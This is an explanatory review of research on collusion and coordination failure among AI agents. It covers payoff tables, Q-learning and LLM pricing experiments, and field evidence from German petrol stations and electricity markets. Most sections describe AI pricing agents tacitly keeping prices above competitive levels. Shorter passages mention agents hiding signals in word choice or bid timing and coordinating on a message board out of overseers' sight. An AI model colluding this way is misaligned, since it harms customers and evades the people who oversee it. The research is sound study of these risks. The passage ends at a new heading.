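# Collusion and coordination failure among AI agents that negotiate, share resources and build systems together

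## What counts as collusion, and what counts as a coordination failure?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and adjusts to the results with little human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A group of agents can produce a bad outcome even when each does its own job competently. One cause is collusion, in which agents work together in a way that harms outsiders or defeats the purpose they were deployed to serve. Another is coordination failure, in which agents fail to work together when doing so would have left all of them better off.

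Agents meet when they negotiate deals, share a limited resource, or design or run a system together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give early examples in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government. Pactum's software negotiates with suppliers for Walmart, though people still respond for the suppliers. Contributors to the open-source project OpenClaw use coding agents to write much of its code in parallel. Drawing on interviews with firms, the researchers conclude that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. Except in coding tools that hand subtasks to worker agents, agents mostly met by accident, through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

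### Three failures, three tables

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by how far the agents' goals agree and whether their cooperation is desirable. When cooperation is desirable but fails, the failure is miscoordination if the agents' goals match and conflict if they partly differ. When cooperation is undesirable and the agents cooperate anyway, the failure is collusion.

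A payoff table with invented scores illustrates the differences. Each cell gives the result of one pair of choices, with agent A's score first and agent B's second. In the first example, two coding agents each build half of a program for the same principal. They must connect the halves through either a new interface or an old, slower one.

| Miscoordination | B uses the new interface | B uses the old interface |
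|---|---|---|
| **A uses the new interface** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses the old interface** | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single party gains by changing its own choice alone. This table has two, one where both agents use the new interface and one where both use the old one. An agent that switches alone from the old interface drops from 6 to 0. So the agents can fail by choosing different interfaces, and they can also settle on the worse of the two equilibria. Hammond and colleagues measure miscoordination by the shortfall from the best joint result, which covers both cases.

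Talking usually solves this kind of problem, because one agent can announce its choice and the other can follow, and neither has any reason to lie. Agents can still fail to coordinate when they have no time to talk, or when neither notices that there is something to settle. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling left. This pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The models are long out of date, but the failures came from mismatched conventions rather than poor driving, since either convention works among drivers who share it.

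Now give the agents different principals and a shared daily quota of paid calls to a web service.

| Conflict | B draws modestly | B draws heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A draws modestly** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A draws heavily** | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

A scores more by drawing heavily whatever B does (14 instead of 10 if B shows restraint, 5 instead of 2 if B draws heavily), and B faces the same choice. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where both score less than if both had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise does not help much, because the agent that makes it still gains by breaking it.

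Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome, among agents with partly different goals, that lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no agent can gain without another losing. The 5, 5 cell is off the frontier, since both agents could get 10 instead. The lopsided 14, 2 cell is on it. The definition therefore covers waste but not unfairness. A negotiation that collapses although both sides wanted a deal is conflict, while a deal that heavily favors one side is not.

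For collusion, let the two agents set prices for rival sellers, and add what customers gain from buying.

| Collusion | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 (customers 5) | 2, 14 (customers 18) |
| **A prices low** | 14, 2 (customers 18) | 5, 5 (customers 25) |

The sellers' payoffs are the same as those in the shared quota. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 forum post, argues that firms that fix prices have solved what is, from their side, a coordination problem much like a prisoner's dilemma. In the one-off Nash equilibrium, both sellers price low, and any price above that level is supra-competitive. If both price high instead (the top left cell), they gain 5 each and their customers lose 20.

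Better AI would also affect the three failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents improve at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because in both cases the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want, and greater skill helps agents pursue those objectives.

### What repetition changes

Sellers set prices repeatedly, so an agent that undercuts its rivals today can expect them to respond tomorrow. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes the simplest strategy that relies on this. A seller starts with the high price and keeps it as long as every seller has done the same. After any undercutting, it charges the competitive price from then on.

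In the table, a seller that undercuts a rival following this strategy earns 14 instead of 10 in that round, but 5 instead of 10 in every later round. The loss of 5 in a single later round exceeds the initial gain of 4, so high prices can last if the sellers give enough weight to the future. The threat of low prices is credible because low pricing by both sellers is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that once one seller prices low, the other can do no better than to price low too. Harrington calls such an arrangement a self-enforcing contract because it needs no court or cartel office.

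In theory, collusion that relies on the threat of retaliation fails when the agents know which round is last. Nothing deters them from undercutting each other in that round. Since they will undercut then anyway, they can't use the threat of it to deter undercutting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Repeated interaction can protect the shared quota in the same way. If two agents respond to restraint with restraint and to overuse with overuse, both may settle on drawing modestly, although any punishment uses up the resource they were trying to save. A principal would therefore welcome the same ability here that harms customers in the other setting.

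### Whose interests set the benchmark

Two suppliers of the same component might agree on a technical standard in one meeting, such as a common message format for orders, and on a price in another. In both cases, rivals arrange to do the same thing and expect to profit. The standard resembles the interface table because it lets buyers switch suppliers more easily and stops ordering agents from misreading each other. The price agreement moves money from buyers to suppliers.

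Even agreeing on a standard can restrict competition. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), which explain how EU law treats cooperation between competitors, a standard will generally not restrict competition if anyone may take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can get access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A rule that binds members to make only compliant products raises the risk to competition considerably. Cooperation can also expose commercially sensitive information, which makes it easier for competitors to coordinate prices later.

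Whether an arrangement counts as collusion therefore depends on people outside it, and researchers disagree about how to include them in the definition. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) adopts a definition by Foxabbott and colleagues based on realised gains and losses, regardless of intention. This is convenient for experiments because researchers don't have to guess what a model intended. A strong version of the definition also requires the agents' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium. The paper tests only the weak version, on the ground that language-model agents need not play equilibria.

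Defining collusion by harm alone is too broad, though. A reader of the forum post points out that when two friends improve one friend's business plan, they leave rival firms worse off, and society calls that fair competition. The post itself gives a more awkward case, in which an untrusted agent tries to hack a data centre, a monitoring agent reports it to human auditors, and the auditors shut the untrusted agent down. The monitor and the auditors have cooperated in a way that harms the untrusted agent.

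Another reader proposes defining collusion as a secret agreement. That definition fits most cartels but fits some AI cases badly. A reply under the post says that people readily used the word "collusion" for a group of OpenAI agents that coordinated through a message board, although investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents meant to evade human detection. A third participant thinks the agents plainly wanted the board hidden. The definition would also count planning a surprise party as collusion.

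The better fix is to keep the harm test and state the benchmark for measuring harm. In a market, outsiders are entitled to expect competition, so cooperation that deprives them of its benefits is collusion. Inside a company's own system, the benchmark is the task the principal set, so a monitor is doing its job if it reports an intruder and colluding if it covers for one. Some cases stay open because people disagree about the benchmark. The post's example is an agreement between AI companies to slow down training, which has the same structure as a pact between firms to spend less on research. Whether the slowdown counts as collusion depends on how dangerous one thinks frontier AI is.

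### Collusion in economics and in law

Economists and courts define collusion differently. Harrington defines it as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supra-competitive outcome and punish it for departing. High prices alone do not qualify, since firms could get them by lobbying the government for a price floor. Courts applying competition law look for an agreement, and EU courts also accept a "concerted practice", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation.

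Conduct can be collusion in the economic sense without being collusion in the legal sense, and vice versa. Harrington imagines two online sellers of identical goods whose managers each install a self-learning pricing program, neither knowing that the other has done so. The programs experiment, and profits at first look slightly lower. Then prices climb and settle above the competitive level. If the programs have learned to reward and punish each other, this is collusion in the economic sense, even though no human has agreed to anything. Conversely, under the European Commission's guidelines, authorities can condemn an agreement with an anti-competitive object without examining its effects, so a cartel can be illegal even if it fails to raise prices.

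Collusion can also be explicit or tacit, depending on how the parties arrive at their strategies. In explicit collusion they agree on them through messages. In tacit collusion they only watch and respond to each other's actions. For example, one agent raises its price by a dollar, the other matches it instead of undercutting, and both learn that raising is safe. Among firms the line is fairly clear, because people who want to conspire generally have to talk.

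The line between explicit and tacit collusion is harder to draw among AI agents. Reid and colleagues describe a steganographic variant, in which agents hide signals in word choice or in the size or timing of a bid. The collusion is explicit because the agents are still exchanging messages, but an observer who misses the hidden signals will take it for tacit. Hammond and colleagues note that two agents' choices can also line up without any communication, because of a common cause such as a shared underlying model. If two copies of one model both happen to set high prices, their behaviour is correlated, but by Harrington's definition they are colluding only if each would also respond to the other's undercutting. An observer cannot tell whether they would from a stable price alone.

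### Who governs the agents

The options for addressing these failures depend on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels, based on the least governance that any two agents in the system share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as when a firm runs coding agents on its private codebase. The firm sets each agent's goals and permissions, controls the channels between them, and can inspect, test or stop the whole system. Reid and colleagues introduce collusion only at the next level, where the principals' incentives diverge. This boundary is too strict. Hammond and colleagues also treat agents as colluding when they share a goal that their principal would reject, and the agents on OpenAI's message board all belonged to one company.

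Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as an online marketplace or a jointly maintained codebase. The study compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes between two national regulators and two air traffic control systems and is routine because both countries follow one framework. Each organisation still governs its own agents, but it cannot see how the others' agents are built or configured, and it cannot test the complete system alone. After a failure, it has logs only from its own side unless the framework combines the logs from all sides. It also cannot take back a purchase or a data transfer once the other side has received it.

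Firms have little reason to look hard for collusion among their agents or to fix it, because agents that keep prices high earn the firms money at customers' expense. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared rules to make monitoring compulsory, and want the marketplace to watch for price movements that no single seller could see as a pattern.

In open environments, no authority governs every agent, so none can compel disclosure, issue identities to everyone or shut down a harmful agent wherever it runs. An agent may not know who its counterparty works for, or even whether it is dealing with an AI. A single operator can also register many identities and pose as many independent sellers. An organisation can respond by limiting what its own agent can do, or by letting the agent trust only counterparties that have adopted the same voluntary standards. The registries and reputation systems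 needed for the second option are still largely immature. Some organisations will lose the control they had under singular governance, the first level, without noticing, for example when a customer first sends an agent to a help desk built for humans.

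## How can independent agents keep prices high without agreeing to?

How well the threat of retaliation keeps prices high depends on how much the sellers value future profit and how many sellers there are. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the exact condition under which the threat works in the simplest kind of market.

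### How patient the sellers must be

Suppose n sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and every customer buys from the cheapest. If all of them charge the monopoly price (the price that maximises their joint profit), they split the monopoly profit M and each earns M/n per period. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one euro earned next period, so that a patient seller has a δ close to 1. A seller that keeps to the high price forever earns

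M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + ...) = M / (n(1 − δ))

If it charges slightly less than the others instead, it takes every customer for one period and earns almost exactly M. The others respond by pricing at cost from then on, so it earns nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good as undercutting if

M / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Sellers | Share of the profit each | Lowest δ that sustains the high price | Highest interest rate per period |
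|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.80 | 25% |

The last column restates the condition for sellers who discount the future only because money earns interest. Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers, for two reasons. Undercutting one rival doubles a seller's profit for a period, while undercutting four rivals multiplies it by five. The seller with four rivals also has less to lose afterwards, because its share of the collusive profit was smaller. At a δ of 0.6, two sellers could sustain the monopoly price but three could not.

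For software, though, a period may last a day or a few minutes. Sellers that reprice daily and face 5% interest a year have a δ of about 0.9999, which satisfies the condition even with thousands of sellers. If markets with more sellers are less prone to collusion, the reasons are mostly outside the formula. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that larger groups find it harder to settle on a common price without discussing it, and that high profits attract new sellers unless something keeps them out. They also stress that theory can be used to identify which outcomes can last, but not which one a given industry will reach. The number of sellers did matter in the language model experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* by Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025). Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three and 3% with five.

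### How Q-learning sets prices

Even when high prices can last, sellers still have to reach them without exchanging messages. Most research on how they might do so uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, so that actions that bring more reward become more likely.

A Q-learning seller is a program that keeps a table with a row for each situation, such as having charged 1.80 last period while its rival charged 1.70, and a column for each price it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, with future profit discounted, that will follow from charging that price in that situation. Usually the program charges the price with the highest estimate in the row for its current situation. Sometimes it picks a price at random, because otherwise it would never try a good price whose estimate was too low.

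After each period it updates a single cell:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Suppose a cell holds 100, the program earns 6 by charging that cell's price, and the highest estimate in the row it moves to next is 110. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the cell's new value is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (6 + 0.95 × 110), or about 101.6.

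The last term allows a program to learn collusion. A price cut may earn a good profit now but lead to a row where every estimate is low, because the rival tends to respond by cutting its price too. The program then lowers its estimate for the price cut and stops choosing it. The programmer has not written anything about rivals' interests or punishment.

### The experiment that started the debate

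Earlier simulations had produced high prices, but Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, also examined the strategies behind them. They had pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market for two similar products. Each program chose among 15 prices, from a little below the one-off Nash equilibrium to a little above the monopoly price. It remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs picked prices entirely at random at first, then experimented less and less. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning and exploration settings and normally ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

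They measured the outcome with an index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0% means full competition and 100% means perfect collusion. The average score was between 70% and 90% across all settings. In the most closely examined setting, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Part of that decline occurred because each additional seller makes the table many times larger, and so harder to learn. With more time to explore, three sellers scored about 75%.

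To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and then both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program that made the forced cut lost money by it in more than 95% of cases. When the forced cut was small, both programs went below that price before recovering. Punishment would produce this further drop, but a simple drift back to the earlier prices would not.

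The programs never learned the permanent retaliation that Harrington describes. A program that experiments at random will eventually undercut its rival by accident, and permanent retaliation would then keep both sellers at low prices.

The experiment's main weakness as a warning about real markets is that the programs learn slowly. At the midpoint of the settings, a session took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years at five minutes per period, although profits began to rise much earlier. Firms could train their programs in simulation first, but what a program learns with one rival transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the score dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Random entry and exit by another seller lowered the score more than any other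 change they tried, but it stayed well above the competitive level.

### Strategy or unfinished learning

A program can also keep its price high by mistake. Suppose it tries undercutting its rival a few times early on, when the rival happens to be charging very little too, and records a poor result. If it then stops experimenting, it may keep charging a high price and never learn that undercutting has become profitable.

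*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reviews several findings of this kind. In work by Abada and co-authors, programs with too little memory to threaten anyone still reached high prices when they explored too little. Hansen and co-authors showed that two identical programs with no randomness experiment in step, so neither ever tests undercutting alone. A 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak is particularly strong evidence against equating high prices with collusion. Its sellers, which chose how much to produce, restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, although such sellers cannot sustain collusion.

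Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who ran the 2020 experiment, accept part of this in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023). They acknowledge that learning programs sometimes settle on high prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design, and they try to explain this by how much and in what way the programs explore. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had studied programs that explore mechanically. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues reply that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

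The defence of the 2020 experiment is strong. When the researchers made the programs short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.35, the score fell to 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest one available. Removing the programs' memory also left only a modest gain. With memory and patience restored, each program came close to the best possible response to its rival, typically giving up less than 0.5% of its profit. The average loss did not exceed 1.2% at any setting, so the programs were not missing a price cut that would have raised their profits much. Without tests like these, a high price doesn't show collusion in Harrington's sense.

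Customers pay the same whether high prices come from collusion or from programs that miss profitable price cuts. For this reason, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supra-competitive price, while warning that the narrower meaning matters to regulators. The distinction also affects how long the problem will last, because a firm has a reason to replace a program that misses profitable price cuts but not one that colludes successfully.

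### High prices with no threats at all

This dispute leaves two explanations for high prices, threats and a failure to optimise. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that there is a third.

In their model, one seller uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the extra profit the seller would have made by charging the best single price throughout, given the prices its rival actually charged. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret per period shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does. A no-swap-regret algorithm also guarantees this for the extra profit the seller would have made by replacing one price with another throughout, for example by charging 40 every time it had charged 50. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that Hartline and co-authors had shown that two no-swap-regret sellers end up at competitive prices, which made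 such algorithms look safe.

Now suppose the second seller ignores the first and draws its price at random each day, anywhere between 0 and 100. To simplify the proof's setting slightly, costs are zero and a customer buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to 100. If the learning seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p/100, the chance that the random price is higher. Its expected revenue is p × (1 − p/100), which peaks at 25 when p is 50. Because the random seller never changes its behaviour, a no-regret learner must end up charging about 50 nearly all the time. The random seller then makes half the sales at an average price of 25 and earns 12.5 a day. Customers pay 37.5 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

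The random seller can't threaten its rival, because it never looks at the rival's price. Prices also stay high if the second seller uses any other strategy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. The learner profits too. To earn a good income, the second seller must often charge a substantial price. The learner could therefore have made money by charging some fixed price below that, and the no-regret guarantee ensures that it does about as well. The researchers can prove only that prices reach a small share of the monopoly price, but in their numerical work, the second seller's best fixed mix of prices pushed the average price to about 74% of the monopoly level.

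The random seller would have earned almost four times as much by charging 49 every day, if the learner's prices had stayed the same. But the learner would respond to a steady 49 by moving to 48 and taking every sale. One could call this response an implicit threat, since it makes undercutting unprofitable, though the learner, unlike Calvano's programs, gives up no profit to punish its rival. It follows its rival's price down because doing so is profitable, as any competitive seller would.

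When the learner uses a no-swap-regret algorithm and the second seller uses its best fixed mix of prices, the two algorithms form an approximate Nash equilibrium, so neither firm could gain noticeably by switching to another program. A rule requiring firms to use no-swap-regret algorithms would therefore have to bind every seller. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that prices become competitive when both sellers use common no-regret methods. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports that Hartline has since argued that some high-price outcomes are better described as non-competitive behaviour by one seller than as collusion. That description fits the second seller well, because that seller would fail a regret test on its own. The proof shows that prices can stay high without threats, but it covers only two sellers and customers who buy the same total amount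 at any price up to the cap, so it doesn't show how often real markets work this way.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, whose prices are public. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the stations' margins changed after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody publishes a list of the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a shorter article with the same main title.

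For each station, the researchers tracked how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They looked for the week when each of these four markers shifted most sharply. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in summer 2017, when software firms were advertising the new tools.

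Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, perhaps because they expect their margins to change anyway. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters help pay for new technology. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The gain came from stations with local competitors. If the software had only forecast demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

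In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted pricing algorithms, and they then rose by almost 40% relative to markets where none did. (A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues put the rise at 28% in markets with two stations.) Stations in the fully adopting markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Together with the rising margins, this quick matching suggests that stations had stopped expecting to gain from a cut, rather than that they were competing harder.

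The study does not show how the software did this. The researchers could not see which product a station used, so they can't tell whether rival programs learned to respond to each other or a single supplier's program set prices for several competitors. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms. The 15% estimate is also reliable only if brands changed nothing else that affects margins when they promoted the software. When a competitor matches a price cut at once, its software may have learned to punish price cuts, or it may be following a matching rule that a person wrote.

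### Electricity markets and the grid

Tacit collusion is plausible in electricity markets because generators bid against the same few rivals every day. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated four generators on a small network, each bidding through a reinforcement-learning agent. After every round, an agent saw its own output and profit and the electricity price at each point of the network, but not its rivals' bids. The researchers trained the agents in 18 settings, which differed in demand, generators' costs and whether the power lines had capacity limits.

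Prices rose much further above cost when the transmission lines had capacity limits. A full line keeps cheap power from reaching customers on the other side, so a generator there can charge more without losing sales, whatever its rivals do. These markups are measured against bids at cost, so they include ordinary market power that would exist in a one-off Nash equilibrium and aren't evidence of collusion.

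To separate the two, the researchers chose three suspicious settings, all with line limits, and applied three tests:

- **Punishment.** They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit and checked whether the others lowered their bids, hurt its profit and later returned to their old bids.
- **Short-sightedness.** They retrained the agents with very little memory and little concern for future profit, expecting bids to fall if collusion had kept them high.
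- **Temptation.** They let the generators take turns choosing the most profitable bid of the moment. In a collusive arrangement, the first to do so should gain at first and end up worse off.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the two low-demand settings pass all three tests. The medium-demand setting has high prices but fails all three. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute those prices to the generators' positions on the network.

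The second test is weaker than this tally suggests. The researchers expected collusive bids to fall when the agents became short-sighted, but bids did not consistently fall. They still counted the test as passed because the punishments disappeared. Agents with almost no memory can hardly punish a past deviation, however, so the disappearance adds little to the first test. Since bids did not consistently fall, much of the high pricing in the two "collusive" settings probably came from the network as well.

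Two other features of the study limit how far the result applies to real generators. The researchers picked the settings most likely to show collusion, so two out of three is not an estimate of how common collusion is. Although the agents bid separately, the part of the training system that evaluated their bids could use joint market information, which competing firms would not normally share.

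## Do language-model agents collude when nobody tells them to?

A firm would have to train one of Calvano's Q-learning programs for hundreds of thousands of periods before using it to set prices. A language model is already trained, so the firm only has to write a paragraph of instructions. In several experiments, language-model agents have kept prices above the competitive level although nobody asked them to cooperate. Some have formed open cartels once they could message each other.

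### Two agents and a paragraph of instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each firm pays 1 per unit. The competitive price is 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92. Every run lasted 300 periods. Before each decision, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and its own notes from the previous period. The researchers did not show it the demand formula or mention that its rival was also a program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

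The researchers made long-run profit every agent's top priority, then ended the instructions in one of two ways. In the profit prompt, they warned agents against "actions which undermine profitability". In the undercutting prompt, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and told agents that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. They ran each version 21 times.

Over the last 50 periods, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.69 under the undercutting prompt and much higher under the profit prompt, where it exceeded the monopoly price in some runs and the firms' joint profit came close to a monopolist's. Fresh agents asked whether pricing below the competitor would sell more answered yes in all 20 trials under each prompt, so the undercutting prompt had not told the agents anything new.

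The same pattern appeared in auctions where two agents bid for an item worth the same to both and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value. Agents bid about that much, and made almost no profit, when they were reminded that higher bids win more often. When they were instead reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value.

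Later experiments support the effect of wording more strongly than the claim that both prompts raise prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and 29% with the undercutting prompt, where the average price fell below that level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4. Prices averaged 1.79, and the firms captured about 43% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

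Telling an agent to care about the long run may encourage it to collude, since patience makes the threat of retaliation work. Fish and colleagues tested this by telling agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price stayed at 1.69. But even a very patient seller prefers a euro today to a euro tomorrow, so this was not really an instruction to be impatient.

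When Keppo and colleagues told two agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 to maximise only the current round's profit, prices settled at the competitive level. When they gave the agents a discount factor of 0.95, so that future profit also counted, prices settled 22% higher. The goal clearly matters, but a real firm would probably tell its agents to maximise long-run profit.

### Fear of a price war

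To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then reset the runs to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again.

Across 3,024 such trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038, so the missing notes cannot explain both results. The inserted fear did affect prices, but the effect was small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

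Whether the fear was justified depends on how rivals respond to a price cut. Fish and colleagues estimate that when a rival's price fell by 1, an agent under the profit prompt lowered its own by about 0.10 in the next period, compared with 0.02 under the undercutting prompt. They read this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

But the response looks too weak to deter price cuts. If one firm permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.60 and its rival responded at the stronger of these rates, the rival's price would eventually fall by about 0.06. Under the study's demand formula, the firm that made the cut would then earn about 14% more than before. The agents might react more sharply to a large, deliberate cut than to the ordinary price movements used for these estimates.

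Four-seller markets show little retaliation either. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the same market to four sellers and used the cheapest models from four companies. Once prices had settled, Gemini agents answered a new undercut with a price cut in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. In 4 of 20 markets run entirely by Gemini, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but it was a mistake that cost both the sellers and their customers money.

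### Can the agents find the competitive outcome?

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) argue that the agents deliberately restrict competition. In their simulation, each firm chooses how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs, and total output determines the price.

In three runs with five GPT-4 firms, whose market shares started between 5% and 35%, average prices ended 12% to 32% above the one-off Nash equilibrium. The four largest firms held back output. The smallest produced more than its equilibrium amount and earned over twice its equilibrium profit. In nine runs with two equal firms, average prices ranged from about 10% to more than 80% above equilibrium.

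GPT-4 did find the equilibrium in all three runs against a firm that always produced the equilibrium quantity, and in all three against a firm that always chose the most profitable response to the previous period. Its investment choices also stayed close to the best available while it was restricting output. These results rule out a general inability to optimise. But another language model is harder to learn from than either of these simpler rivals, because its output keeps shifting.

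Keppo's short-sighted agents provide better evidence. They reached the competitive price even against copies of themselves, while the same model charged more when future profit counted. If the agents had merely overlooked profitable price cuts, the short-sighted ones should have charged high prices too.

GPT-5-mini's behavior is harder to interpret. In Keppo's tests, two patient agents settled on a price of 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and two short-sighted ones settled on about 1.05, barely above cost. A short-sighted agent could have more than tripled its immediate profit by charging about 1.33. Telling patient agents to avoid collusion also brought the price down to about 1.04. The model seems to have priced high or low in response to its instructions, without working out which price was most profitable.

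### More sellers and mixed models

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between language models is fragile, partly because it weakened as they added sellers. However, they measured every price rise from 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. The competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows, and Lee puts it at 1.33 with four. The last column below applies the same demand formula to each number of sellers.

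| Sellers | Final price | Rise above 1.47 | Rise above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers reached a price of 2.00, which is what a monopolist with three products would charge, although they may have chosen it because it is a round number. The five-seller figure is the cheapest seller's price, so the average was higher. Prices in the five-seller market never stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, which was the researchers' test for convergence, but each added seller makes that test harder to pass. Prices fell with more than three sellers but stayed above the competitive level.

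Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program disrupted collusion more. After 1,000 rounds, the lower of the two prices was 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% above it if the program was still learning, and prices had not settled in either pairing. But 1,000 rounds is very short for Q-learning, and the program that was still learning chose its prices at random more than half the time for roughly the first 170 rounds, so the result may reflect a difficult start more than a lasting incompatibility.

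Deshpande and Jacobson also brought prices close to equilibrium by having a program run the two largest firms and always choose the most profitable response to the previous period. Those two firms made up 60% of the market, so their extra output alone would have pushed the price down.

Differences between language-model agents protected customers less when the agents used a newer model. Keppo and colleagues found that the price rise with two DeepSeek agents shrank from 22% to 10% when they made one agent short-sighted, and to 7% when they hid the rival's past prices from one agent. With the newer GPT-5-mini, the same changes reduced a 57% rise only to 36% and 42%, respectively.

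Lee mixed models from different companies and scored the results on Calvano's index, where 0% is competition and 100% is monopoly. Markets run entirely by Claude scored 79%, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT markets scored below zero, but only because their prices drifted so high that sellers lost too many customers.

| Market of four sellers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
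| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each, including GPT | 2% |

Overall, mixed markets did not score significantly lower than uniform ones. No particular pair differs significantly from uniform markets after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons, so the results for pairs are tentative. The drop in the market with all four models is better supported.

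The agent that raises prices tends to gain less than the agents that follow it. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and pushed up prices in its markets, while DeepSeek agents charged about six cents less than Gemini and earned more. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired agents given two different prompts. The agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. A firm whose agent leads prices up therefore has a reason to replace it with one that follows.

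### When agents can send messages

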